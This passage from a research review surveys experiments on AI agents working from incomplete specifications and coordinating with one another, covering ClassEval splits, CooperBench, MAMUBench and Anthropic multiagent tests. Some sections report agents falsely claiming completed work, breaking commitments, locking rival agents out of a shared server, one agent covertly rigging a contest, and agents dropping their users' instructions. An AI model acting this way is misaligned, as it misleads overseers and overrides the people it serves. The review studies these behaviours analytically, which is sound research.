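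Some agents have nobody to ask about missing information, but an agent may not ask even when someone is available. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask even though its instructions let it question a user who could answer, and Gemini 3 Flash did the same during code repair.

An agent may also fail to notice that it has made an assumption. Tests by Huang and colleagues offer suggestive evidence of this. Agents asked more often about a missing goal than an ambiguous one, perhaps because an absent instruction is easier to notice than a vague one. The agents rarely asked about missing constraints, and a request that omits a rule may give no hint that the rule exists.

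Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with vague wording lowered success more than deleting it. With Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, the success rate was 19.2% after vague replacements and 29.6% after deletions. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" encourages a confident but wrong assumption. Huang and colleagues found lower success with missing information than with ambiguous information, but the results do not necessarily conflict. Huang and colleagues' versions with missing information often remove more of the task than their ambiguous versions do, whereas Pu and colleagues applied both changes to the same details. Neither result proves that agents failed to notice the gap, because an agent may notice it and continue anyway.

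Training is another plausible cause, but this is still a conjecture. If a model learns mostly from finished answers, it sees few examples of stopping to ask for a missing detail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that training should not prioritize task completion alone, but they did not compare training methods. Training can teach an agent to ask. Given a set of vague instructions, an agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering in 85.6% of cases. Given a mixture of vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. These results make the explanation more credible, but they do not show that ordinary training causes other agents not to ask.

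Rewards for completion could also encourage guessing. If a test counts only finished tasks and nobody answers questions, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy even when it usually fails. Such a score can be misleading. With constraints missing, completion rose by 5.7 to 6.9 points over the full task for the two GPT-5.6 models, but every run that completed the task broke at least one rule. Developers could change the incentive by scoring questions too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes one benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalizes both unnecessary questions and failures to seek help. These studies did not test whether completion rewards during training made today's agents less likely to ask.

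### When guessing is the better choice

The failure taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues includes failing to ask for clarification, but an agent that asked about every open choice would be useless. A user who asks for a short program does not want to approve the name of every variable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on language treats underspecification as a common feature of human communication.

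These studies do not measure how often agents fill everyday gaps correctly. The 41.1% from Yang and colleagues covers requirements that at least one person considered important, and Pu and colleagues deliberately favoured details that were hard to guess. Both studies leave out the many trivial choices that agents make without anyone noticing, so agents may well fill most everyday gaps correctly.

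*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions. The researchers trained a model to favour relevant questions that a user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Frequent interruptions may also make people less careful. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which Anthropic connects with approval fatigue.

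The user may not know the answer either. In one case from *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Across the benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Attempts with a conflicting answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

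An agent that is missing a detail should ask the user about it if (a − g)L > c, where g is the probability that the agent guesses correctly, a is the probability that it gets the detail right after asking, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the loss from asking. Suppose a mistake leads to an hour of rework, a question takes five minutes and the user always gives the right answer (a = 1). If the agent has a 95% chance of guessing correctly, asking saves an average of three minutes of rework, so it should guess. If the chance is 80%, asking saves an average of 12 minutes, so it should ask.

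Agents seem to respond more to c than to L. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when its instructions described the user as busy, which means a higher c. But Ji and colleagues found that agents were almost as willing to act when the instructions indicated that a mistake would affect shared systems and be hard to undo, which raises L.

The rule can also lead to a different decision when two agents share the choice. Suppose the user wants one option and each agent independently picks it 95% of the time. Both are right only about 90% of the time, so guessing loses nearly six minutes on average. Asking the user one five-minute question and passing the answer to both agents would then be worthwhile. But an agent that considered only its own 95% chance of being right would still guess.

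## Experiments that split an incomplete specification between two agents

In *The Specification Gap*, the source of the earlier example about job advertisements, Chacón Sartori varied the amount of detail in a specification and the number of agents. Two agents did much worse than one at every level of detail. Missing detail hurt the pair more than the single agent by some measures of the loss, but not by others.

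### How the experiment worked

Chacón Sartori took 51 tasks from ClassEval, a set of hand-written Python problems in which a model has to write a whole class. Each problem comes with a *skeleton* of the class, which includes the *constructor*, a method that sets up an object's data when a program creates the object, for example by making `students` an empty dictionary. For each of the other methods, the skeleton has a *signature* (the method's name and the values it takes) and a *docstring* (a written explanation of what the method should do).

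Each skeleton had four versions. The first, L0, had full docstrings. L1 and L2 had progressively less detail, and L3 had only bare signatures. One class, `AssessmentSystem`, keeps student records. At L0, the docstring for adding a course score mentions `self.students` and shows its contents after a sample call, so a reader can see that it is a dictionary containing a dictionary of courses for each student. At L3, the agent sees only that the method is called `add_course_score` and takes a name, a course and a score.

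In the single-agent condition, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the whole class. In the split condition, two copies of the same model each wrote half of the methods without communicating, and a program joined the halves. One copy's instructions specified lists as the "design convention", and the other's specified dictionaries. The single agent also saw the constructor, whereas each paired agent had to write its own without seeing it.

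The table shows the average percentage of tests that the finished classes passed. Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment on 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The Haiku figures are averages of three runs. Some gaps are 0.1 off from the difference between the scores shown because of rounding.

| Detail | Sonnet 4: one agent | Sonnet 4: two agents | Gap | Haiku 4.5: one agent | Haiku 4.5: two agents | Gap |
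|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (full docstrings) | 88.6 | 58.2 | 30.4 | 86.6 | 61.1 | 25.5 |
| L1 | 77.8 | 43.0 | 34.8 | 75.5 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| L2 | 66.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 66.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| L3 (bare signatures) | 55.8 | 24.6 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 25.4 | 29.8 |

The gap between the pair and the single agent varied widely between tasks. With Sonnet 4, the pair beat the single agent on 13.7% of tasks at L0 and 5.9% at L3. Chacón Sartori says the pair won when an agent's assigned preference happened to match the structure the tests expected. The gap was no larger for classes with more methods, but it was small for classes with simple data, where the choice between a list and a dictionary made no difference. This fits the distinction between open and shared choices.

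### Points, proportions and failures

Removing all the docstrings lowered the single Sonnet agent's score by 32.8 points and the pair's by 33.6 points. By this measure, missing detail did almost the same harm whether or not the agents shared the work. Chacón Sartori compared the gaps between the single agent and the pair at the four levels with a Friedman test, which checks for differences between several conditions tried on the same tasks. The differences were not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.074). The gap may still change between levels, because results varied so much between tasks that a test on 51 of them could easily miss a moderate change. The gap was less steady with Haiku, where it grew by 13 points between L0 and L1 and then shrank again.

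The pair lost a larger proportion of its L0 score than the single agent did. With Sonnet, the single agent lost 37% and the pair lost 58%. With Haiku, the losses were 36% and 58%. These percentages are calculated from the published averages, and Chacón Sartori did not test them for significance.

The proportion is informative if a joined class passes a test only when its individual methods are right and its two halves fit together. If removing docstrings made the methods worse but did not affect how well the halves fit, the pair would keep the same fraction of the single agent's score at every level. That fraction is 66% at L0, so the pair would score about 37% at L3. It scored 24.6%, which suggests that the halves fit together less often when detail was missing.

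The pair's success rate fell by a larger proportion than the single agent's, but the single agent's failure rate rose by a larger proportion. The single agent failed 11.4% of tests at L0 and 44.2% at L3, almost four times as many. The pair's failure rate rose from 41.8% to 75.4%, which is less than double.

All three descriptions are accurate. Percentage points are the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to spend an hour writing docstrings, because that hour would gain about 33 tests in every 100 with either one agent or two. None of the three explains why the pair failed. Finding the cause requires an experiment that varies the information about shared choices separately from the rest of the specification.

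### Hiding the constructor

Chacón Sartori came close to doing so in a second experiment on 50 tasks, in which he either showed the constructor to both the single agent and the pair or hid it from both. The constructor determines whether each collection in a class is a list or a dictionary, and these are some of the most important shared choices. The table's "ratio" columns give the pair's score divided by the single agent's. The ratios are again calculated from the published scores, without a significance test.

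| Detail | Constructor visible: one agent | Two agents | Ratio | Constructor hidden: one agent | Two agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 88.4 | 70.8 | 0.80 | 81.1 | 59.3 | 0.73 |
| L1 | 77.4 | 58.5 | 0.76 | 63.5 | 43.5 | 0.69 |
| L2 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 0.80 | 54.8 | 37.2 | 0.68 |
| L3 | 56.5 | 43.5 | 0.77 | 44.8 | 24.9 | 0.56 |

With the constructor visible, the pair scored between 76% and 80% of the single agent's score at every level. With the constructor hidden, that figure fell from 73% to 56%, and most of the drop came at the last step. A plausible explanation is that docstrings describe how each agent's methods should behave and sometimes also reveal how the class stores its data. If the constructor already shows how the data is stored, removing the docstrings lowers the scores of one agent and two by about the same proportion. If the constructor is hidden, the docstrings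 may be the only indication both agents have of which structure to use.

A count of conflicting data structures supports this explanation. Chacón Sartori's software found an average of 0.6 conflicts per task when the agents could see the constructor and 1.3 when they could not. The 0.6 figure stayed the same as he removed docstrings.

The pattern is weaker when measured in points. Hiding the constructor increased the pair's loss between L0 and L3 by 7.1 points (from 27.3 to 34.4) and the single agent's by 4.4 (from 31.9 to 36.3). With 50 tasks, the gap of under three points between these increases could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives some, but far from conclusive, support to the idea that missing detail is especially harmful to shared work when it would have settled a shared choice.

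It also shows that part of the gap in the main experiment came from giving the single agent more information. Averaged over the four levels, a single agent with the constructor scored 72.3% and a pair without it scored 41.2%, a gap of about 31 points. The gap was 15.7 points when both had the constructor and 19.8 when neither did. So between half and two-thirds of the original gap remains when the single agent and the pair have the same information. Chacón Sartori calls this remainder the cost of coordination.

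### How much comes from the implanted preferences?

That remainder also includes the effect of telling one agent to use lists and the other to use dictionaries, since the single agent had no such instruction. If it had been told to prefer lists, it might also have done worse on classes whose tests expect a dictionary. Chacón Sartori argues that the preferences cannot explain the gap, because the gap persisted when both agents could see the constructor and were told to keep it. But the agents still had opposing preferences then, and an agent that keeps the constructor may still write methods that suit a different data structure.

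He also argues that the preferences are realistic, because developers reuse instructions from old projects and models learn different habits from their training data. But his tests cannot show how often agents would disagree without these preferences.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, ran a similar comparison without any preferences. They tested eight models, none of them Claude models, on the 100 ClassEval tasks. Each model wrote classes in three ways: all at once, one method at a time with the earlier methods in view, and one method at a time in isolation. The third way resembles a group of agents that cannot communicate, although it uses a separate call for every method instead of two agents. All three included the constructor.

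Liang and colleagues also varied the quality of the specification because they found many faults in ClassEval. Some docstrings were incomplete or inconsistent, some signatures did not match the intended code, and some tests depended on files or the current time. They completed the docstrings, corrected the signatures and made the tests reliable. The table gives the percentage of classes in which every method was correct, averaged here over the eight models.

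| How the model wrote the class | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 38.5 | 46.6 |
| One method at a time, earlier methods in view | 28.8 | 41.8 |
| One method at a time, in isolation | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Writing methods in isolation lowered scores by 14 points on the original tasks and 12 on the repaired ones. Isolated writing scored 63% as high as writing the class all at once on the original tasks, and 74% as high on the repaired ones. This resembles the result from *The Specification Gap*, where the effect of detail on shared work was also small in points and larger in proportion. The gap narrowed for five models, stayed the same for one and widened for two. The repairs also changed the tests, so the improvement did not come only from better specifications.

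These results make it unlikely that implanted preferences explain the whole gap, though they may explain some of it. On the repaired tasks, isolation reduced the percentage of correct methods by about 10 points on average, from 75.5% to 65.4%. Chacón Sartori's pair fell 17.6 points behind with full docstrings and the constructor visible. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the difference between these figures does not measure the effect of the preferences.

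Writing a class in pieces lowers scores much less when whoever writes each piece can see the one before it (middle row of the table). On the repaired tasks, models working this way scored within five points of their result for writing the whole class at once. Two of the eight, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, scored slightly higher when writing in pieces.

Isolation lowers accuracy much more for some models than for others. In *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), a harder set of class-writing tasks, writing the parts separately reduced the share of fully correct classes from 27.9% to 17.7% for GPT-5.1, from 45.1% to 21.7% for Kimi-K2, and from 44.7% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single fault in the assembled class, such as a missing import, can make every method fail at once, so incompatible guesses may not be the main reason for a drop that large.

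*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) measured how often one model's guesses match by having each model write ten programs for each of a set of short, underspecified problems. Depending on the model and the problem set, all ten programs behaved the same way for 50.3% to 73.0% of the problems. The comparison covered what the programs do, not how they store data, so parts taken from two matching programs could still be incompatible.

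Mismatches between agents arise in real coding tools even when nobody has told the agents to prefer different designs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code rebuilt a Python library. It assigned the code and its tests to different subagents without fully describing the interface between them. The first combined test run had nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the code with the tests. This single case cannot show how common the problem is.

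Several other features of *The Specification Gap* limit how far its exact figures generalize. The agents did not all run at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and this may account for some of the differences in scores. Both models are Claude models, and newer Claude models may behave differently. The study is a single-author preprint, and no other group has repeated its full design.

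### Detecting conflicts before the tests run

Chacón Sartori also wrote a program to find conflicts between the two halves of a class before joining them. It analyzes the structure of the code without running it or calling a language model. If one agent sets up `students` as a list and the other as a dictionary, the program reports a conflict. He compared its reports with the results of the main experiment and counted a task as failed if the joined class passed fewer than half of its tests.

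At L3, the detector flagged 30 tasks, 29 of which had failed (96.7% precision), but it missed 14 of the 43 failures. At L0, it flagged 23 tasks, only 10 of which had failed, and missed 8 other failures. Some false alarms came from agents that stored data differently in ways that did not affect the tests. Some missed failures involved agents that used the same structure but disagreed about details within it.

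Chacón Sartori concludes that the detector is most reliable when specifications are weakest, but much of the improvement comes from more tasks failing. A program that flagged every task would have been right 84% of the time at L3, where 43 of the 51 tasks failed, and 35% of the time at L0. The detector beat this baseline by about 12 points at L3 and 8 at L0, so its advantage grew only a little. The opposing preferences probably helped the detector too, since Chacón Sartori chose lists and dictionaries partly because software can easily detect conflicts between them.

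### Repair or a fresh start?

In another experiment, with 53 tasks, a third agent received both halves and had to merge them into one working class. Chacón Sartori varied whether this agent had full docstrings or bare signatures, and whether it received a report from the conflict detector. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

| Specification given to the merging agent | Without a conflict report | With a conflict report |
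|---|---|---|
| Bare signatures (L3) | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| Full docstrings (L0) | 88.9 | 82.3 |

A single agent with full docstrings scored 88.3% on the same tasks. Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to repair the damage from poor coordination and that conflict reports add nothing. He thinks knowing that two agents disagree is of little use without knowing which one is right.

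But the merging agent may have ignored both halves and written the class itself instead of repairing them. Its scores fit this explanation. With full docstrings, it did about as well as the single agent, and with bare signatures, it scored 52.7%, against 55.8% for the single agent in the main experiment. If the two halves had contained useful work, the merging agent should have done better than the single agent, which started from scratch.

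This affects how widely the result applies. If one agent can take in the full specification and write the whole class, there is little reason to divide the work. Developers have more reason to use several agents on projects too large for one, where a merging agent could not simply start again.

In this experiment, the two halves scored 0.0% when joined without a merging agent, whereas joined halves passed 24.6% of tests at L3 in the main experiment. The difference is puzzling because both experiments used opposing preferences and hid the constructor. Chacón Sartori attributes the zero in his worked example to a clash between lists and dictionaries, but the main experiment had the same clash.

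The code printed for `AssessmentSystem` suggests a different cause. The agents appear not to have received the class name or the correct signatures, even though, according to the experiment's description, they had the L3 skeleton. Both agents called their class `Unknown`, and one wrote an `add_student` method that takes a student's ID and name, whereas the skeleton's signature takes a name, a grade and a major. Tests that create an `AssessmentSystem` or add a student with three values would fail whichever data structure the agents chose. This is only one example, but a score of exactly zero over 53 tasks also points to a fault that affected all of them.

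If so, the increase from 0.0% to 88.9% greatly overstates how much damage the merging agent undid. The test of conflict reports would also be less convincing. The report for `AssessmentSystem` lists conflicts over `students`, `courses` and `scores`, but the constructor in the skeleton sets up only `students`, so the merging agent was reading about conflicts over data that the finished class did not need. With bare signatures, it passed 14 of the 31 tests for this class without the report and only 2 with it. Reports on two halves that follow the right interface might be more helpful.

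### What happens in larger codebases

Other studies have tested divided work on larger programs and newer models, though most vary either the information or the number of agents. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents working for different people on the same code. Each agent had a clear request but did not know about the other's. One person might ask for a sort that ignores capitalization, while another asks for an option to reverse the order. Each agent can satisfy its request by replacing the same line of code, but the two replacements conflict.

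The 155 tasks are of two kinds. In 70 *complementary* tasks, the agents' changes have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In 85 *contradictory* tasks, both agents have to change the same code. Simply combining two separate solutions to these tasks fails, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. The table compares one agent that had both requests with two agents that worked at the same time without knowing about each other.

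| | Complementary: one agent | Complementary: two agents | Contradictory: one agent | Contradictory: two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% | 62% | 16% |
| Open-weight models (average) | 72% | 53% | 60% | 19% |

Neither implanted preferences nor the limits of Sonnet 4 explain the gap, because these agents had no implanted preferences and used Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. However, the drop on contradictory tasks is partly due to selection, because Mediratta and colleagues kept a task only if its two reference solutions failed when combined. The complementary tasks are a better guide because their reference solutions work together. Even there, the single agent knew about both requests and each paired agent knew about only one, so the gap combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of missing information, as does the main comparison in *The Specification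 Gap*. The next section covers what happened when these agents could send messages.

The harm also depends on where the task is divided. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a small test in which the coding agent Codex either worked alone or divided the task among several workers. On a migration whose parts depended closely on one another, Codex succeeded in all three attempts alone but in only two of six when it divided the work. On a set of independent fixes of similar size, it succeeded in all three attempts either way. Claude also completed all the independent fixes in both conditions, and was 30% faster with subagents. These samples are too small to estimate success rates, but the pattern fits Parnas's advice about modules.

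*Contract-Coding* (2026) has parallel agents work from a shared document that lists the parts of a program and their interfaces. Without this document, success on a task called Plane Battle fell from 100% to 65%. The researchers attribute much of the drop to agents forgetting to build required parts, so the drop does not measure how much harm incompatible guesses cause. The experiment also does not show whether losing the document would have hurt a single agent less.

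When requirements are open to interpretation, adding more can create more opportunities for agents to disagree, even if nothing has been removed from the specification. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), two agents independently translated the same document into a formal specification. In a control test where both used the same model, they agreed on 78.6% of documents with one to three constraints, 52.8% of those with four to seven, and 15.4% of those with eight or more. The last figure comes from only 13 documents. The agreement model predicts this kind of decline as shared choices accumulate.

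*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) controlled how many shared details an agent was missing. The agent had to write code that called four helper functions, while a separate change altered between zero and four of them. The change renamed a helper, added a required input or altered the type of value it returned. When the change involved names or inputs, an agent that did not know about it failed on every altered helper and on no others. An agent that saw the change first had no such failures. Giving the agent a description about 130 tokens long reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04 across all three types of change.

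In that experiment, each missing detail caused one failure because the tasks left the agent almost no other way to write the code. To see how often such conflicts occur in real projects, Xia and colleagues found 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Agents implemented the two changes in each pair separately, and the researchers combined the results. Just 1 of 834 runs had a failure that appeared only in the combined code.

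They had initially found many more, but running the same tests on each agent's code alone and on the combined code showed that most of those failures occurred because one agent's part was already broken. A low score for combined code is therefore weak evidence of conflict unless researchers also know how each part performs alone. The same is true of *The Specification Gap*, where some tests would have failed even if the two halves had matched perfectly.

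The Django result probably understates how often unsupervised agents conflict. Developers had already reviewed and accepted the original changes, and may have resolved incompatibilities then. The selection also excluded pairs whose changes overlapped in the text of the code, about 36% of the candidates in one typical batch. When Xia and colleagues changed 12 real Django helpers without telling the agent, 105 of 108 runs failed. So when an agent doesn't know that a shared interface has changed, code that relies on the interface is very likely to break, but these experiments do not show how often agents working in parallel make such changes.

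## Experiments in which the agents can talk to each other

Agents that can exchange messages do not have to guess each other's choices. One can ask whether `job_listings` is a list or a dictionary, or announce that it is a list. Messages should therefore settle most shared choices with little effort if the agents raise the right ones and act on the answers, but in the experiments so far they often fail to do so.

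### Pairs of programmers with a message channel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent in a pair has to add a different feature to the same code, and sees the description of its own feature but not its partner's. Eight of the researchers wrote the features, tests and reference solutions, starting from real changes to the libraries. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

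For each group of related features, the researchers also wrote a single solution that includes all of them and passes every test, so the features can always be combined. But the separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks, so two agents that ignore each other are likely to write solutions that conflict too.

The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code, and neither can see the other's copy. Either can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next step. At the end, a program merges the copies and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the single-agent baseline, one agent receives both descriptions and writes both features.

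| Model | One agent | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Across all five models, pairs with messages solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 30%, which seems inconsistent with the counts in its appendix. Some gap is unsurprising, since the single agent starts with both descriptions and each paired agent with one. The pairs could have used messages to make up for this, but their success rates were nearly the same with and without them.

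### Fewer collisions, but no more successes

Messaging helped pairs of agents solve more tasks when their code changes were combined with an ordinary Git merge, which reports a conflict if both agents have changed the same lines. GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messaging and 13.9% without it. For Claude, the figures were 16.7% and 12.3%.

This advantage vanished because the researchers' software repaired many of the collisions that messages would have prevented. If an ordinary merge failed, the software tried keeping both versions of the disputed lines, and then used a small model trained to clean up simple conflicts. On a project that rejects conflicting changes outright, messages would have improved GPT-5's score by about six percentage points. But even after the repairs, pairs did far worse than single agents, so most of the gap must have another cause.

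When pairs of agents included a plan in their first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Conversations in conflict-free runs also mentioned line numbers more often, an average of 32.6 times compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These are correlations, and planning may be easier on tasks that are less prone to conflict, but Khatua and colleagues found that early planning was associated with fewer conflicts in seven of eight difficulty bands.

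### A conversation about line numbers

One failed run shows what the agents left out. The task came from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Its `groupby` filter groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The other had to add `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function signature.

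The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They identified lines 1161 to 1230 as the shared region and agreed that the second agent would put its option directly after the first agent's. To avoid a collision, the second agent included both options in its version. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was True by default, which would make the filter treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The first agent had used the correct default, False. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

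The default became a shared choice once the second agent decided to write both options, but only the first agent knew the value. Khatua and colleagues write that the pair never discussed the default, but they also note that the first agent stated it and the second never confirmed it. If the first agent did state it, the detail was lost in the conversation, perhaps among 3,000 words about where to edit. The researchers suggest that a single message asking the partner to use exactly `case_sensitive: bool = False` would have prevented the failure.

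The agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers told the agents to give exact file paths and line numbers, divide files into ranges that did not overlap, and prevent merge conflicts, but not to agree on default values, data formats or behavior. They wrote these instructions by fixing problems they saw in earlier runs, and they report that better wording brought only marginal gains. But all the published results use this version, so they do not show how well the agents would coordinate if they were also told to agree on what the code should do.

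### Why the messages did not help

Khatua and colleagues used a language model to look for three faults in the conversations: repetition, unanswered questions and false statements. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, so repeated status reports took steps away from other work. In one run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer, so the two continued without a decision. In another, an agent reported with a check mark that it had added two parameters to a constructor, but only one was there after the merge. Its partner couldn't check before the merge because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

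The researchers also read 50 failed runs by hand to find the underlying cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent explained its work clearly, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | An agent did not share a plan, answer a question or report its progress effectively | 26% |

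In about three-quarters of these runs, an agent had stated a plan or made a promise before the failure occurred, so these failures are closer to disobedience than to missing detail. Khatua and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training may be partly to blame, because it teaches models to be wary of claims they cannot verify, and an agent on a separate copy of the code has to trust its partner's claims.

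The breakdown comes from a small sample, and 26% of fifty runs is only 13 runs. It probably also understates the role of choices that nobody mentioned. The researchers' rules for labelling the larger set of failures require evidence from the conversation before a failure counts as one of coordination. If two agents silently choose different data structures, the only evidence may be in the code, and the failure would then count as faulty programming under these rules.

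On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also meant another feature that had to work, the rate would have fallen somewhat even without any conflict.

### Facts spread across a group

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models might share information better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this on several later Claude models. The test uses a *hidden profile*, a kind of problem that psychologists have long given to groups of people. Four agents must choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has information that the others lack, and all the facts together favour the right one. The agents discuss the decision and then vote.

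A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time over 400 runs, while groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so their discussions usually failed to overcome the misleading facts that every agent had.

The agents all had the goal of answering correctly, and together they had every fact they needed, so the failure came entirely from how they shared and used information. According to Anthropic, this can happen in groups of people when someone never volunteers a fact, or mentions it but lets it drop once a consensus has formed. The scores are low partly because the task is designed so that the facts every agent has always point to a wrong answer. A similar situation could arise in practice if an orchestrator gives every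 subagent the same mistaken summary and each finds one piece of evidence against it.

### Larger teams on one codebase

Anthropic also gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and nobody told them how to divide the game into parts. They had to settle thousands of open choices among themselves, and many of these choices affected other agents' code.

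In groups of 80, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 *pull requests* (proposals to merge a change into the game's main code), respectively, but few were merged. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes merged while also working on files that other agents had written.

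Keeping to separate files resembles Parnas's advice to hide decisions inside modules. It avoids collisions without any discussion, but it does not guarantee that the files work well together. All the games were bad, but Anthropic attributes this largely to the models' poor taste in games, so the result is weak evidence about coordination. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. The experiment also did not have a single agent build the same game for comparison, so it cannot show how much was lost by dividing the work.

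Agents often made the same choice when they needed to make different ones. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in the repository. In another experiment, over half of a swarm chose to build one of two kinds of program, although the agents could have used the forum to agree on different ones. Sinishaw and colleagues found the same weakness in two-player games, and it persisted here even though the agents could talk.

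### Instructions that cannot all succeed

In a third Anthropic experiment, the agents had clear but incompatible instructions. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language and put the result on the same server. Their specifications didn't mention the conflict, and at first none of the agents knew about the others.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They undid each other's work and protected their own. In many runs they locked the others out of the server, and some agents gave up.

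Anthropic reports how each conflict ended, which is only an indirect measure of how often the agents worked out its cause. A run counted as a truce if all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict, which happened in 98% of Mythos 5's 120 runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, cleaned up the damage, and asked a person to decide. But some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace, so a truce did not always mean that the agents had understood the situation early.

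Agents that worked out the cause of the conflict could stop fighting, but they still had to choose which language to use. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its language. The agents reached a decision through the contest, but none of the three users had agreed to it.

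### One agent for everyone or one for each user

When several people share a resource, their agents may lack information about each other's users, and the users may want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied the combination of these two problems in 77 scenarios. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent, and tested the teams with and without direct messages between agents. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

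The scenarios are set in four environments. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers have computing jobs to run overnight, and the shared budget is too small for all of them. In the second, four developers want to merge changes before a deadline but share one or two machines for testing them. In the third, personal assistants order a group meal or book a trip, and the outcome counts as a success if it meets one user's specific request. The fourth is a clinic with no free appointments, where agents have to fit in urgent patients by rescheduling routine ones.

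The table shows the results for the first three. The scores for the computing budget and the merge queue are percentages of the best achievable value, and the scores for group bookings are percentages of runs that honoured the request.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team with messages | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
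| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Group bookings | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Messages helped here, unlike in CooperBench. Without them, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved 7% and 2% of the best value, and the teams making group bookings rarely met the request.

### Missing information or conflicting interests

The clinic separates the two problems best, because Paliskara and colleagues varied where the information was and left the competition for appointments unchanged. In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has just started an antibiotic that can interfere with it. His record says he needs a blood test on the day he starts any such medicine. In the *assembled* version, he explains all this in one call. In the *scattered* version, he only asks to move next week's routine test. His daughter later calls about her inhaler, reaches a different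 agent and mentions his antibiotic in passing. Each call sounds routine, and only someone who connects the two can see that he needs an appointment that day.

A coordinator takes both calls, while in a team each call goes to a different agent. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agents booked the urgent patient in time and found another appointment for anyone they moved.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team | Gap | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team | Gap |
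|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 4.0 | 92.6 | 56.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 0.3 | 70.2 | 44.9 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 3.5 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 12.2 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 14.4 |
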